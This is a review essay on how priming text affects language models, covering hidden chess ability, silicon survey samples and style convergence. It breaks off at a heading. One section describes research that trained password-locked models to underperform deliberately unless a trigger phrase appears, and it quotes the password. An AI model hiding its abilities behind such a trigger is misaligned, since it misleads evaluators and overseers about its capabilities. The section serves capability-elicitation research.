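When Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs to explain the drop from 33.3 to 27.6 with a single example, they found that GPT-3 had treated the example and the next sentence as parts of one story. Priming with forum posts could cause the same error. For instance, a bus driver mentioned in a post could appear in an answer to an unrelated question about a shirt.

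### Chess

The best-known case for hidden ability comes from chess. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a text instead of replying in a conversation. Slatton (2023) had just tried to get GPT-4, a chat model, to play chess. He gave it long instructions, descriptions of the board and chain-of-thought prompts, and it still lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead.

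He then gave the new model a plain list of moves, formatted like the record of a grandmaster game. It played at about 1800 Elo, the strength of a good club player. (Elo is a rating scale on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% against them, counting a draw as half a win.) It beat level 4 of the chess engine Stockfish, rated around 1700, and lost to level 5, rated around 2000. Another user ran 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and also estimated about 1800. In those games, 99.7% of the model's roughly 8,000 moves were legal.

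Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, published a prompt of this kind. It uses PGN, the standard notation for recording games. The header presents the game as a draw between two of the strongest players in history, with Garry Kasparov as White and Magnus Carlsen as Black. Their ratings and the first move come last:

```
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4
```

The model continued with "e5", the standard reply. Carlini's program then added the next move to the record and asked for another continuation. The model played well even in positions that had never appeared online, and it made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. Carlini doubted that the names and ratings mattered much, but he didn't test this. Names and ratings don't create playing strength, since Slatton's grandmaster-style prompt produced only club-level play.

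The game record brings out much of the model's chess ability, but not all of it. Slatton noticed that after the model blundered, it could often predict the move Stockfish would play to exploit the mistake. The model had the knowledge it needed to avoid the blunder but didn't use it when choosing its own move.

Carlini also points out that the model continues the game record rather than picking the best move. When he played the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king on the second move, the model moved its own king out too. That is one of the worst replies available, but it is likely in a real record because people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking.

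He also gave the model puzzles preceded by either the game as people had played it or a legal but absurd sequence of moves that led to the same position. The model did only half as well after the absurd sequence. Perhaps it inferred that the players were weak and predicted weak moves, as the inference account suggests, or perhaps the strange moves made it lose track of the board. Counting the model's illegal moves would help distinguish these explanations, since weak players still mostly play legal moves.

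### Why the chat models failed

The completion model's skill at chess may come from its training data. Willison (2024) quotes a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4's training text included chess games in PGN, and only those by players rated 1800 or higher. The completion model may have had similar data, which would fit its rating. At the time, no other company's model had shown any skill at chess. A poster in Slatton's thread also suspected special training, because someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier. But training data can't fully explain the skill, since GPT-4 was trained on such games and still played badly in a chat.

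The format of the prompt explains more. Willison summarises experiments by the blogger Dynomight on GPT-4o, another chat model. Three examples of inputs with valid moves and the expected outputs greatly improved its chess. Making the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing its own also helped, probably because this put a game record right before the answer. Willison reports that GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with such prompts. Three examples can't teach a model to play like a club player, so they may have helped by showing it what a reply should look like.

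Chat training might also have destroyed the ability. GPT-4o's recovery is evidence against this as a complete explanation, though the training may still have weakened the ability or made it harder to draw out. In an online discussion started by Rauno, a commenter passes on a claim that chat models can still play well and that a little fine-tuning restores the ability. The claim is secondhand, but it is consistent with GPT-4o's recovery. Most likely, the training data supplied the ability and the format largely determined whether the model showed it. A fair test would compare a chat model with its base model on the same game records.

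A negative result about a model's abilities can quickly go out of date. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued against the common belief that ChatGPT couldn't play, and put its rating at around 1000 with the right prompt. A note later added at the top says that the post understates the ability and gives 1800 to 2000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Some of that rise comes from switching models rather than from better prompting.

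There is little evidence for this view in current models. ChessBench, by the machine-learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield, tests how well language models play chess. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) uses it to argue that language models were barely at novice level in July 2026. The accompanying paper, *ChessBench* (2026), reports that only 8% of Claude Opus's moves were legal, rising to 73% when the prompt listed the legal moves. It concludes that such models don't keep track of the board. Claude wrote the paper, so it deserves some caution.

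Like the dictionary in the translation example, a list of legal moves supplies part of the ability under test. The 73% result is therefore no evidence that the model could work out the legal moves itself. It is also strangely low for choosing from a list, which suggests that the model had some problem unrelated to the board. The 8% result is a failure under one prompt, which, given the history of GPT-4o, is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

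### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

With chess, nobody outside OpenAI knows what the models learned in training. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose, training models to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Most of the training prompts without it contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish" or a few chess moves, so that the models learned not to treat other text as the password.

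The main tasks were writing code, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the letter of the correct option carries little information.

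On MMLU, examples in the prompt sometimes failed to restore the hidden performance, while fine-tuning usually restored it. The training setup partly explains this, because the MMLU prompts included a correctly solved question even when the model was learning to answer badly. The models had therefore been trained to answer badly after a correct example, which ordinary models presumably haven't. Still, the result shows that a correct example in the prompt can fail to reveal an ability that fine-tuning easily recovers.

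In a variation that resembles the chess case more closely, the researchers replaced the password with a difference in format, so that a model did well on mathematics problems in English with LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and badly on problems in Spanish with plain-text formulas. After fine-tuning on only a few examples, the model gave correct answers in Spanish, although it had never practised giving good answers in that format.

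Fine-tuning also has limits. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the password-locked models ended up better than that model but often far below their own hidden level of ability. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities in ordinary models may be harder to draw out, because whatever hides them is more complex than a password.

### Examples with no outside answers

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) give perhaps the strongest evidence that examples can reveal knowledge. They asked Llama 3.1 base models to judge whether answers to trick questions were true (TruthfulQA), whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct (GSM8K), and which of two assistant replies was better (Alpaca). Given a carefully written prompt with no examples, the models did little better than guessing.

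The researchers then had each model label a set of examples for itself. The method searches for the labels that maximise this score:

> U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

D is the set of labelled examples, xᵢ is one item and yᵢ is its label. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled correct, and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D). The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

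The table compares zero-shot accuracy with accuracy after fine-tuning on outside labels or on the model's own.

| Task | Zero-shot | Outside labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K solutions | 48% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The outside labels are the benchmark's correct answers for the first two tasks and ordinary human judgements for Alpaca. Wen and colleagues also tested prompts with as many labelled examples as would fit (160 for Alpaca) and chat models with no examples. The self-labelling method beat the chat models by a large margin.

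The starting labels were random, so the information that raised the TruthfulQA score from 60% to 91% must have come from the model, apart from what the rules about contradictions supplied. In a further control, which used prompts with many examples, the model's own labels worked much better than randomly altered labels of equal accuracy. The benefit therefore depended on more than how many labels were right, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the labels have to match the model's existing understanding of the task.

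Self-labelling did no better than chance when the rule was arbitrary and the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in what the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. Information about someone's private taste has to be given to the model, through either priming text or a description.

The models might also have memorised the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues doubt this, partly because zero-shot accuracy was near chance. That reason is hard to reconcile with the elicitation view, on which a model can know the answers and still fail a zero-shot test. Their better evidence is that the method also worked on private training data for an assistant.

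### One example that made most models worse

If priming text only drew out abilities the model already has, adding a helpful example should rarely hurt. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) gave 36 chat models four words, such as "dog", "catch", "throw" and "frisbee", and asked for a sentence that used them in the order given. They tried all 24 orders of each set. Then they added one example, with the words "apple", "place", "tree" and "pick" and the answer "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick."

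That sentence works for any four words in any order, so a model that copied it would get a perfect score. The table shows how often some of the models used all four words in the right order.

| Model | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-405B | 74.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 66.8% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.1% | 24.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 22.1% |

Two Llama models improved a lot, a few others improved slightly, and most got worse. Every model also produced more similar sentences for different orders of the same words. For GPT-3.5, the share of distinct sentences fell from 76% to 59%. Sakai and colleagues found that models often rearranged the words into a natural sentence instead of following the pattern.

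The falls in score are compatible with step 4 of the argument, because those models had already shown that they could do better. But they mean that a primed score can't be assumed to be the model's best. The gains are just as hard to interpret. A model that writes "My favorite words are dog, catch, throw, and frisbee" has followed the instruction without composing a sentence about a dog, so the example may have shown it how to avoid the task.

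### Teaching or revealing

Examples sometimes teach a model something new, which is an objection to the elicitation view. Kossen and colleagues' models learned to tell two particular people apart from labelled messages, and the labels gave them information they couldn't have had beforehand. Whether examples teach an ability or draw out an existing one has to be settled for each task.

The cleanest design compares two models that perform equally badly but only one of which has the ability, such as a password-locked model and the weak model it imitates. Both get the same priming text and then the same new problems. If only the locked model improves, the text drew out an ability it already had, but if both improve equally, then either both learned from the text or it made the problems easier.

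For an ordinary model, where nobody knows which abilities are hidden, a researcher can vary the task instead. One set of problems might use real successive discounts and another an invented rule, such as always halving the second discount, with the same number of solved examples for each. If the model learns the rule from the examples, they should help with both sets. If they only help it recognize a task it already knows, they should help mainly with the real discounts. The invented rule should be about as complicated as the real one, or a difference in difficulty could produce the same result.

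Corpus-primed prompting also needs a comparison with unrelated text, because the priming text usually contains no solved problems. Suppose the model gets 60% of new discount problems right with the bare question and 80% after the forum posts. That would be good evidence that it could already do the arithmetic. But if it also gets 80% after a page of bus timetables, the improvement doesn't depend on who wrote the posts.

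## The view that priming text makes the model answer as the population would

On this view, a model primed with a population's text should answer as the population would, mistakes included. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a forum's users would answer the shirt question, and 40% of them would wrongly say $26. If a model primed with their posts gives the correct answer, $27, in all of 200 runs, it fails as a stand-in for the forum, because about 80 of those answers should have been $26.

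### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for such stand-ins in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that a language model has learned the outlooks of many groups, rather than having a single bias, and that a suitable prompt can select one of them. They looked for what they called algorithmic fidelity, meaning that the model reproduces the links between ideas, attitudes and circumstances found among a group's members.

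They gave four criteria for it. People shouldn't be able to tell the output from human text. Readers should be able to infer from the output what kind of person the prompt described. The output should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. The fourth, which they called pattern correspondence, is that the relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. A good imitation of style could largely meet the first three criteria. Only pattern correspondence clearly requires the model to get the population's opinions right.

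They ran three tests on GPT-3. In the first, it listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans, as people with various backgrounds had done in an earlier survey. Human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists. In the second, GPT-3 was given profiles of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, and filled in whom each had voted for. Its answers correlated with the respondents' reported votes at 0.90 or more in 2012, 2016 and 2020. But the profiles included party and ideology, and most Americans vote for the party they identify with, so guessing that each respondent voted for their own party would also have done well.

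In the third and most demanding test, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to 11 survey questions, laid out as an interview, and answered a twelfth. Argyle and colleagues then measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. The mean difference between the GPT-3 and human values was only −0.026. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average, and the test compared whole samples, so it doesn't show that GPT-3 predicted any particular person's answer.

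The prompts in the first two tests were closer to persona prompts than to corpus priming. Each was a short "backstory" of first-person sentences such as "Racially, I am white" and "Politically, I am a strong Republican". The researchers wrote the template and filled in the blanks from survey data, so the wording doesn't reflect how the respondent writes. The third test was closer to priming because the 11 answers were a real person's choices, although in the survey's words.

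### Life stories and interviews

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, replaced the template with long life stories. They had a language model answer an open request like "tell me about yourself" thousands of times. They estimated the demographics of each story's narrator, matched the stories to real respondents in Pew Research Center surveys, and put the survey questions after each matched story. Their method, Anthology, matched the distribution of human answers up to 18% better than earlier ways of prompting and improved measures of consistency by up to 27%.

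A model wrote these stories, though they read like something a person might write. Anthology therefore tests whether a detailed, natural-sounding narrator works better than a list of attributes. If the model has learned a stereotype of retired farmers, its life story of a retired farmer may contain the same stereotype, which will then affect the answers.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with 1,052 real US adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, following a script that covered their life story and their views on social issues, and made up its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants then completed the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a personality questionnaire, five economic games with real money, and five experiments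 from published studies. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

For each participant, the researchers put some information about that person in a prompt, told the model to imitate the person, and asked it the survey questions. They removed GSS questions that overlapped with the interview script. When a prompt included the person's survey answers, they left out the questions being tested.

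The repeat survey matters because people don't always give the same answer twice. If someone repeats their answers only 80% of the time, no simulation should be expected to match them much more often than that. The first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, therefore divided the model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. The result is the 85% in *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this means the model matched the participants' answers 85% as often as the participants themselves did, not that it matched 85% of the answers. The figure for prompts with only demographics was about 70%.

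The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the raw figures. The table's last column divides each figure by 79.5%, the participants' own consistency.

| What the prompt contained | GSS answers matched | Relative to own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
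| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview with 80% removed at random | 67.1% | 84% |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% | 86% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| *No model: the most common answer for everyone* | 59.3% | 75% |

The last row is a baseline for judging the others. Giving every participant the sample's most common answer already scores 75% on the normalised scale. A demographic prompt that includes age, race and party scores only about one raw point higher than this baseline, while the interview scores ten raw points higher.

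The summaries were bullet points that a language model wrote from each transcript, keeping the facts and dropping the person's way of speaking. Using them in place of the full interview lost only 0.7 of the 9 points that the interview had gained over demographics. So on multiple-choice questions, nearly all the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said it. The summaries may have stated some things more plainly than the speaker did, which could hide a small benefit from the speaker's own wording. Even a random fifth of the interview kept about three quarters of the gain.

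The self-written paragraph supports the same conclusion, since it did no better than a list of demographics. Writing by the right person is not enough if it isn't relevant to the questions. By Park and colleagues' count, the interviews stated the answer to about one GSS question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Three forum posts about buses and textbooks give much less basis for inferring answers.

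Interviews had no such benefit for behaviour. In the economic games, no prompt predicted people's choices better than the sample average, and prompts with survey answers tracked individual choices less closely than demographic prompts. In the five experiments, simulations with the combined prompt got the relative sizes of the effects right (a correlation of 0.92) but overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for the demographic prompt. The sample size an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so someone who planned a study from the combined-prompt simulations would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

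Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that sells simulations of people, but they had already designed the study and collected the data. The study's main weakness as evidence for this view is that each prompt contained only one person's words. The study shows that a person's own account helps a model predict that person, but it doesn't test whether text from many people makes the model answer like the group.

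### A group's answers as examples

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, worked at the level of groups. In persona steering they told the model which group to answer for, such as Democrats. In few-shot steering they also showed it how that group had answered several other questions. They scored the result by total variation distance:

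> TVD(p, r) = ½ × Σₖ |pₖ − rₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of the group that chose option k, and rₖ is the share the model gives it. The distance is the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. If 60% of the forum answers $27 and 40% answers $26, while the model gives $27 a share of 90% and $26 a share of 10%, the distance is 0.30.

Examples generally brought the models closer to the group than a persona did, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that answers to other questions are worth far more than demographics. The examples were percentages, however, so they gave the model facts about the group without any of its prose. (The models were also better at stating a group's percentages than at producing single answers in those proportions.)

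Current models get quite close by this measure. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a distance of 0.0607 for Claude Opus 5.5 on European opinion surveys, with a few examples in the prompt, so about 6% of answers would have to change. But a small distance can be easy to reach without knowing anything about the groups. On another set of questions, the paper's own model scored 0.0449, while giving every group the national figure scored 0.0556, a difference of about one answer in a hundred.

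A harder test is whether the model can predict which way a group differs from the rest of the country. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 80.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. (A prediction of no difference counted as half right.) The language model's answers do reflect some information about groups, but they were only modestly more accurate than the statistical model's.

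### From one set of answers to another

Answers to some survey questions may help a model predict answers to others simply because the questions are nearly the same. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tried to make the prediction test harder. They used a survey of Taiwanese voters taken after the January 2024 elections. The model received a respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, then predicted that person's answers to 14 others. Each of the 14 was still related to at least one of the 28, so the study didn't test predictions on an unrelated subject.

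The best of three open models, Qwen3.5 27B, got 52.1% of answers exactly right. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 46.6%, and a random forest, a standard statistical method, scored 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents. Ku and colleagues describe the language model as reaching roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy without any training on the survey. But it improved on the most common answer by only 5.5 points, a little under half of the random forest's 11.7. The prompt also included the overall distribution of answers, so the model could have scored 46.6% without any information about the respondent.

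As in the United States, demographics were close to useless, though the country and language were different. A statistical model that used only demographics scored 47.0%. Accuracy was highest on questions tied to party loyalty, such as which party best improves welfare (67%, averaged over the models). It was lowest on where the respondent stood between independence for Taiwan and unification with China, where the models averaged 23% and the random forest scored 56%.

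Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on a subject as sensitive as sovereignty. I'd expect hedging to cluster answers around the middle of the scale, but two of the three models spread their answers more widely than the respondents did. The models may just be wrong about how Taiwanese voters' views on sovereignty relate to their other opinions.

### Predicting what a person writes next

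*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested free text instead of fixed-choice survey answers, using conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million exchanges between people and a chatbot. The prompt contained a person's first message and the chatbot's reply, and a model had to write the person's next message or indicate that there wouldn't be one. The instructions were to match the intent, content and style of the first message, so this is corpus priming with a single piece of text.

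Nine models each responded to 2,000 English conversations under 46 usable prompts, producing 828,000 simulated messages. Ivey and colleagues compared these with the real messages on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style. For most measures, they tested whether the simulated messages varied across conversations as the real ones did, for example whether the model wrote a long message where the person had.

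The models matched people's messages fairly poorly, and did best with people who already wrote like a language model. Changing the prompt affected the match more than changing the model, which made little difference. Ivey and colleagues had twelve of the paper's authors do the same task, and they did better than the models on grammar but not on vocabulary, meaning or style. Much of the poor match therefore comes from the difficulty of guessing a stranger's next message from one example. The models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

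The models clearly differed from people in how rarely they ended a conversation. The real person wrote nothing more in 1,239 of the 2,000 conversations, whereas the simulated person carried on 87.1% to 98.6% of the time, depending on the model. On a combined measure of how well they identified the endings, the models scored between 0.02 and 0.21, compared with 0.55 for ending at random and 0.60 for the human annotators. A forum simulated this way would have far too many replies, even if each post copied the population's spelling well.

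### Groups that come out too uniform

The most serious objection is that simulated groups contain too little disagreement. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, gave two reasons to expect identity prompts to misrepresent groups. Outsiders often write the text that mentions a group, so a model told to answer as a member may repeat their views instead. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours a group's typical answer over the range of its members' answers. They found both problems in four models, in studies with 3,200 participants.

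Newer models still do this. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, 30 times each. The usual method, "slow" sampling, asks for a few answers at a time in separate requests, while "fast" sampling asks for a respondent's whole questionnaire at once. Fast sampling took 50 hours of computing instead of 335, cost half as much, and produced results that were at least as faithful.

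Neither method was accurate enough to replace a survey. Both estimated average opinions on immigration and ethics moderately well but understated how much people differed. Lam and colleagues also made maps in which two answers lie close together if the same people tend to choose both. The maps from the simulated respondents looked little like the map from the real ones. Checking the averages question by question would not have revealed either problem.

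Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, give the clearest account of what goes wrong. They built a persona for each of 14,000 people in the European Social Survey and compared the model's answers to 15 attitude questions with that person's own. The spread of answers to a question has two parts:

> Var(y) = Var(E[y | x]) + E[Var(y | x)]

The first part is the difference between personas, where x is the persona and E[y | x] is the average answer of people who fit it. The second is the disagreement among people who fit the same persona. The table gives both as fractions of the total variance in the human answers. The paper reports the figures between personas, and the rest can be calculated from the share of each model's own variance that the persona explained.

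| | Between personas | Within personas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Gemini's total variation looks almost right, but too much of it is between profiles and too little is within them. Real people with the same profile disagree a great deal, while the model's answers for them are much alike. Running the same persona again doesn't fix this, because the variation between runs came to only 12% of the human variation missing within profiles. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the average answer for the profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answer of the real person the persona was based on.

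This explains how a silicon sample can match a group's averages but get individuals wrong. It also conflicts with the simplest version of the inference account. If the model inferred which group the text came from and then sampled an answer as a member of that group would, repeated runs should disagree as much as the group's members do. In practice, the answers vary less and are more like guesses at the group's typical answer.

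Defenders' first reply is that any method of prediction narrows the spread, because the best guess about a person is usually close to the average. In Ku and colleagues' study, the random forest narrowed it more than Qwen3.5 did, to 0.72 of the real spread compared with 0.84. This is a fair defence of using a model to predict individuals, but not of using one to produce a silicon sample, which is supposed to vary as a real set of people would.

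The better reply is that flattening comes from prompts that say too little about each person. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions. The spread of simulated answers was 0.70 of the real spread with demographic prompts and 0.87 with prompts containing interviews and survey answers. The richer prompts also made attitudes sort less neatly by ideology. They closed about half of the gap on seven of the eight distortions, eliminating none, but did not reduce the models' tendency to play economic games too rationally.

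Their most informative comparison used a simulation that had no information about the person. Answers based on demographics agreed with this generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Answers based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. A study of forum posts could run the same check. If the primed answers resemble the model's unprimed answers more than they resemble the forum members' answers, the posts haven't made the model answer as the members would.

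Text by members of a group should also help with Wang and colleagues' worry that models portray a group as outsiders see it, because the prompt then contains the group's own account of itself. But a model given thirty students' essays in one prompt may still answer as an average student would. Researchers can introduce at least some of the disagreement between students by giving the model one student's essays at a time and combining the answers afterwards.

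### Results that depend on the set-up

Estimates from silicon samples can also change for reasons unrelated to the population. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024), ChatGPT took on personas and rated 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in the ANES, but individual ratings varied less than the survey's, and their relationships with personal characteristics often differed from those in the survey. Small changes in wording shifted the results, as did rerunning the same prompt three months later.

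In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) found that a small change in wording can shift a model's answers. Their simulated voters leaned towards socially approved answers on subjects such as refugees and health insurance. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of asking directly, reliably reduced the lean for two of three models. Most of their other changes in wording had no dependable effect across questions. They also found that, of the eight attributes in the profile, mainly ideology and party affected the answers.

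In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much freedom this leaves a researcher. He simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 defensible ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and whether it received the questions together or separately. Set-ups that ranked the participants well often got the distribution of scores or the correlation between the questionnaires wrong.

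He then repeated Argyle and colleagues' third test with 66 set-ups. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Depending on the set-up, a researcher using the same survey could honestly report that silicon samples capture the structure of public opinion or that they don't.

Researchers can avoid some of this by using a model with fixed, downloadable weights, so that it doesn't change between runs, and by choosing the set-up on one group of people before testing it on another. Rich prompts may also make the results depend less on the set-up. Park and colleagues tried several prompts and levels of reasoning effort on 64 of their participants and found no difference in accuracy. Suchecki and Florès still see a use for silicon samples in testing draft questionnaires and comparing broad segments of a population, where a rough answer is enough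 and real people will check it later.

Corpus-primed prompting adds its own choices, such as which posts to include, how many, and in what order. Xie and colleagues reordered examples in their experiments and showed that order can matter a lot. A study that reports one selection of posts in one order has tested only one of a very large number of possible set-ups.

### What the model knows and the population doesn't

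Priming also can't remove what the model has already learned. A prompt full of letters from the 1920s will make old-fashioned answers more likely, but the model still knows what happened over the following century. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, note that telling a modern model to answer as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably keep out later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. Real letters might work better than an instruction, but they leave the same knowledge in the weights.

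The alternative is to train a model only on the population's text. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, was trained on about 260 billion tokens of English text, all published before 1930. Unless some documents were misdated, that text contains nothing about the Second World War, so no prompt has to suppress knowledge of it. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict the model's moral judgements. Those who talked with Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral.

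That result is about the participants, and Yakura and colleagues say clearly that such a model doesn't show what people in the 1920s believed. Its text came from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases, and most people alive at the time wrote none of those. Forum posts have the same limitation on a smaller scale, because they come only from users who post. A student who reads the forum the night before an exam but doesn't post may be the most likely to answer $26.

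## The view that priming text mainly transfers style

On the style view, the three forum posts made the primed answer, "27, the second discount comes off the 30 not the 40", sound as if a fifteen-year-old wrote it, but the model would have reached $27 without them.

This view starts from the observation that priming text contains more evidence of style than of opinions or abilities. Every sentence of a post has spelling, punctuation and word choice, so forty words are enough to show that these writers skip apostrophes and capital letters. Few sentences contain an opinion, and fewer still show how well the writer handles percentages. No sentence in the three posts shows the latter. In the earlier invented example, style gave far more evidence than substance about where the posts came from.

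Style is also easier to continue than opinion. A model can leave out apostrophes whatever the subject, but to give a forum user's view on a new question, it must have learned that view or be able to infer it.

If an answer sounds like a student wrote it, readers can easily assume that a student would have given that answer. A researcher might then attribute the answer to the population when only the wording came from the population's text.

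This argument assumes that style transfers from the prompt to the output. There is plenty of evidence on whether it does, but that evidence is more mixed than the argument implies.

### Scoring a match in style

People in conversation tend to drift towards each other's way of speaking, which linguists call convergence. The usual way to measure it is to count function words, such as "the", "of" and "not". They mean little on their own, they turn up whatever the subject is, and people choose them mostly without thinking. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, use eight categories of them: articles, prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs, adverbs, negations, personal pronouns and impersonal pronouns. The score for one category is:

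> LSM = 1 − |f₁ − f₂| / (f₁ + f₂ + 0.0001)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the shares of each text's words that belong to the category, and the small constant prevents division by zero. The overall score is the average over the eight categories. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that both texts use every category at the same rate.

Six of the 40 words in the three forum posts are articles (15%), compared with three of the 11 words in the reply about the shirt (27%), so articles score 0.71. Negations also score 0.71. The posts contain conjunctions, such as "or", but the reply has none, so conjunctions score 0. Neither text has a personal pronoun, so personal pronouns score 1, a perfect match.

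The score is unstable for texts this short. A single "because" in the reply would raise the conjunction score from 0 to above 0.7. Durandard and colleagues warn about this and mostly score whole conversations.

A high score also doesn't show that one text influenced the other, because two texts of the same kind match fairly well by chance. A study therefore needs an unrelated-prime baseline, which measures how well the output matches text the model was never shown.

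### Models that finish other people's conversations

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) gave a model at least the first five turns of existing two-person dialogues and had it write the next speaker's turn. They then compared the model's reply with the turn just before it. They also compared that turn with the human reply from the original dialogue and, as a baseline, with a random line from the same collection.

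The dialogues came from practice conversations for English learners, film scripts and radio interviews. The sixteen models were base and chat versions of four sizes of Llama 3 and four of Gemma 3, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows results for the largest models on the everyday conversations, as percentages.

| Reply written by | Function-word match | Words not in the previous turn | Overlap in names |
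|---|---|---|---|
| The original speaker | 53.8 | 75.7 | 1.5 |
| Nobody (a random line) | 50.5 | 78.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 57.1 | 67.6 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 52.8 | 73.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 56.6 | 68.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat | 49.3 | 76.1 | 6.7 |

The original speakers matched function words only about 3 points better than a random line did. The base models matched them about 6 points better, so they converged roughly twice as much as people. The models also reused far more of the previous speaker's words than the original speakers did, and this difference was significant in 38 of the 48 combinations of model and collection.

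Some of this extra matching comes from leaving words out, not from imitation. Base models use fewer quantifiers, such as "some", than people do, and only about a quarter of the preceding turns contain one, so leaving them out usually counts as a match. In one dialogue, a customer orders ten of something from a florist. The original florist offers to add "some baby's breath", while Llama asks only whether the customer wants delivery, and Llama gets the better score for quantifiers. The paper's finding of too much matching in length is unreliable, because its length scores for radio interviews are identical to those for film scripts.

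The chat models converged less on function words, and Gemma 3 27B did worse than the random line. But the chat models repeated names from the previous turn more often than people did.

Blevins and colleagues also compared the first turn each model wrote with all the earlier turns. People resemble their own earlier turns more than the other speaker's, and on most measures the models' replies showed the same pattern. A model can therefore keep two voices in a prompt distinct, at least when the speakers take turns and are labeled, which is encouraging for prompts that mix several writers.

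Blevins and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on complete documents, often by a single author, which teaches the model to predict a consistent style. This is the inference account, and it would also explain structural priming.

### Chat assistants and their users

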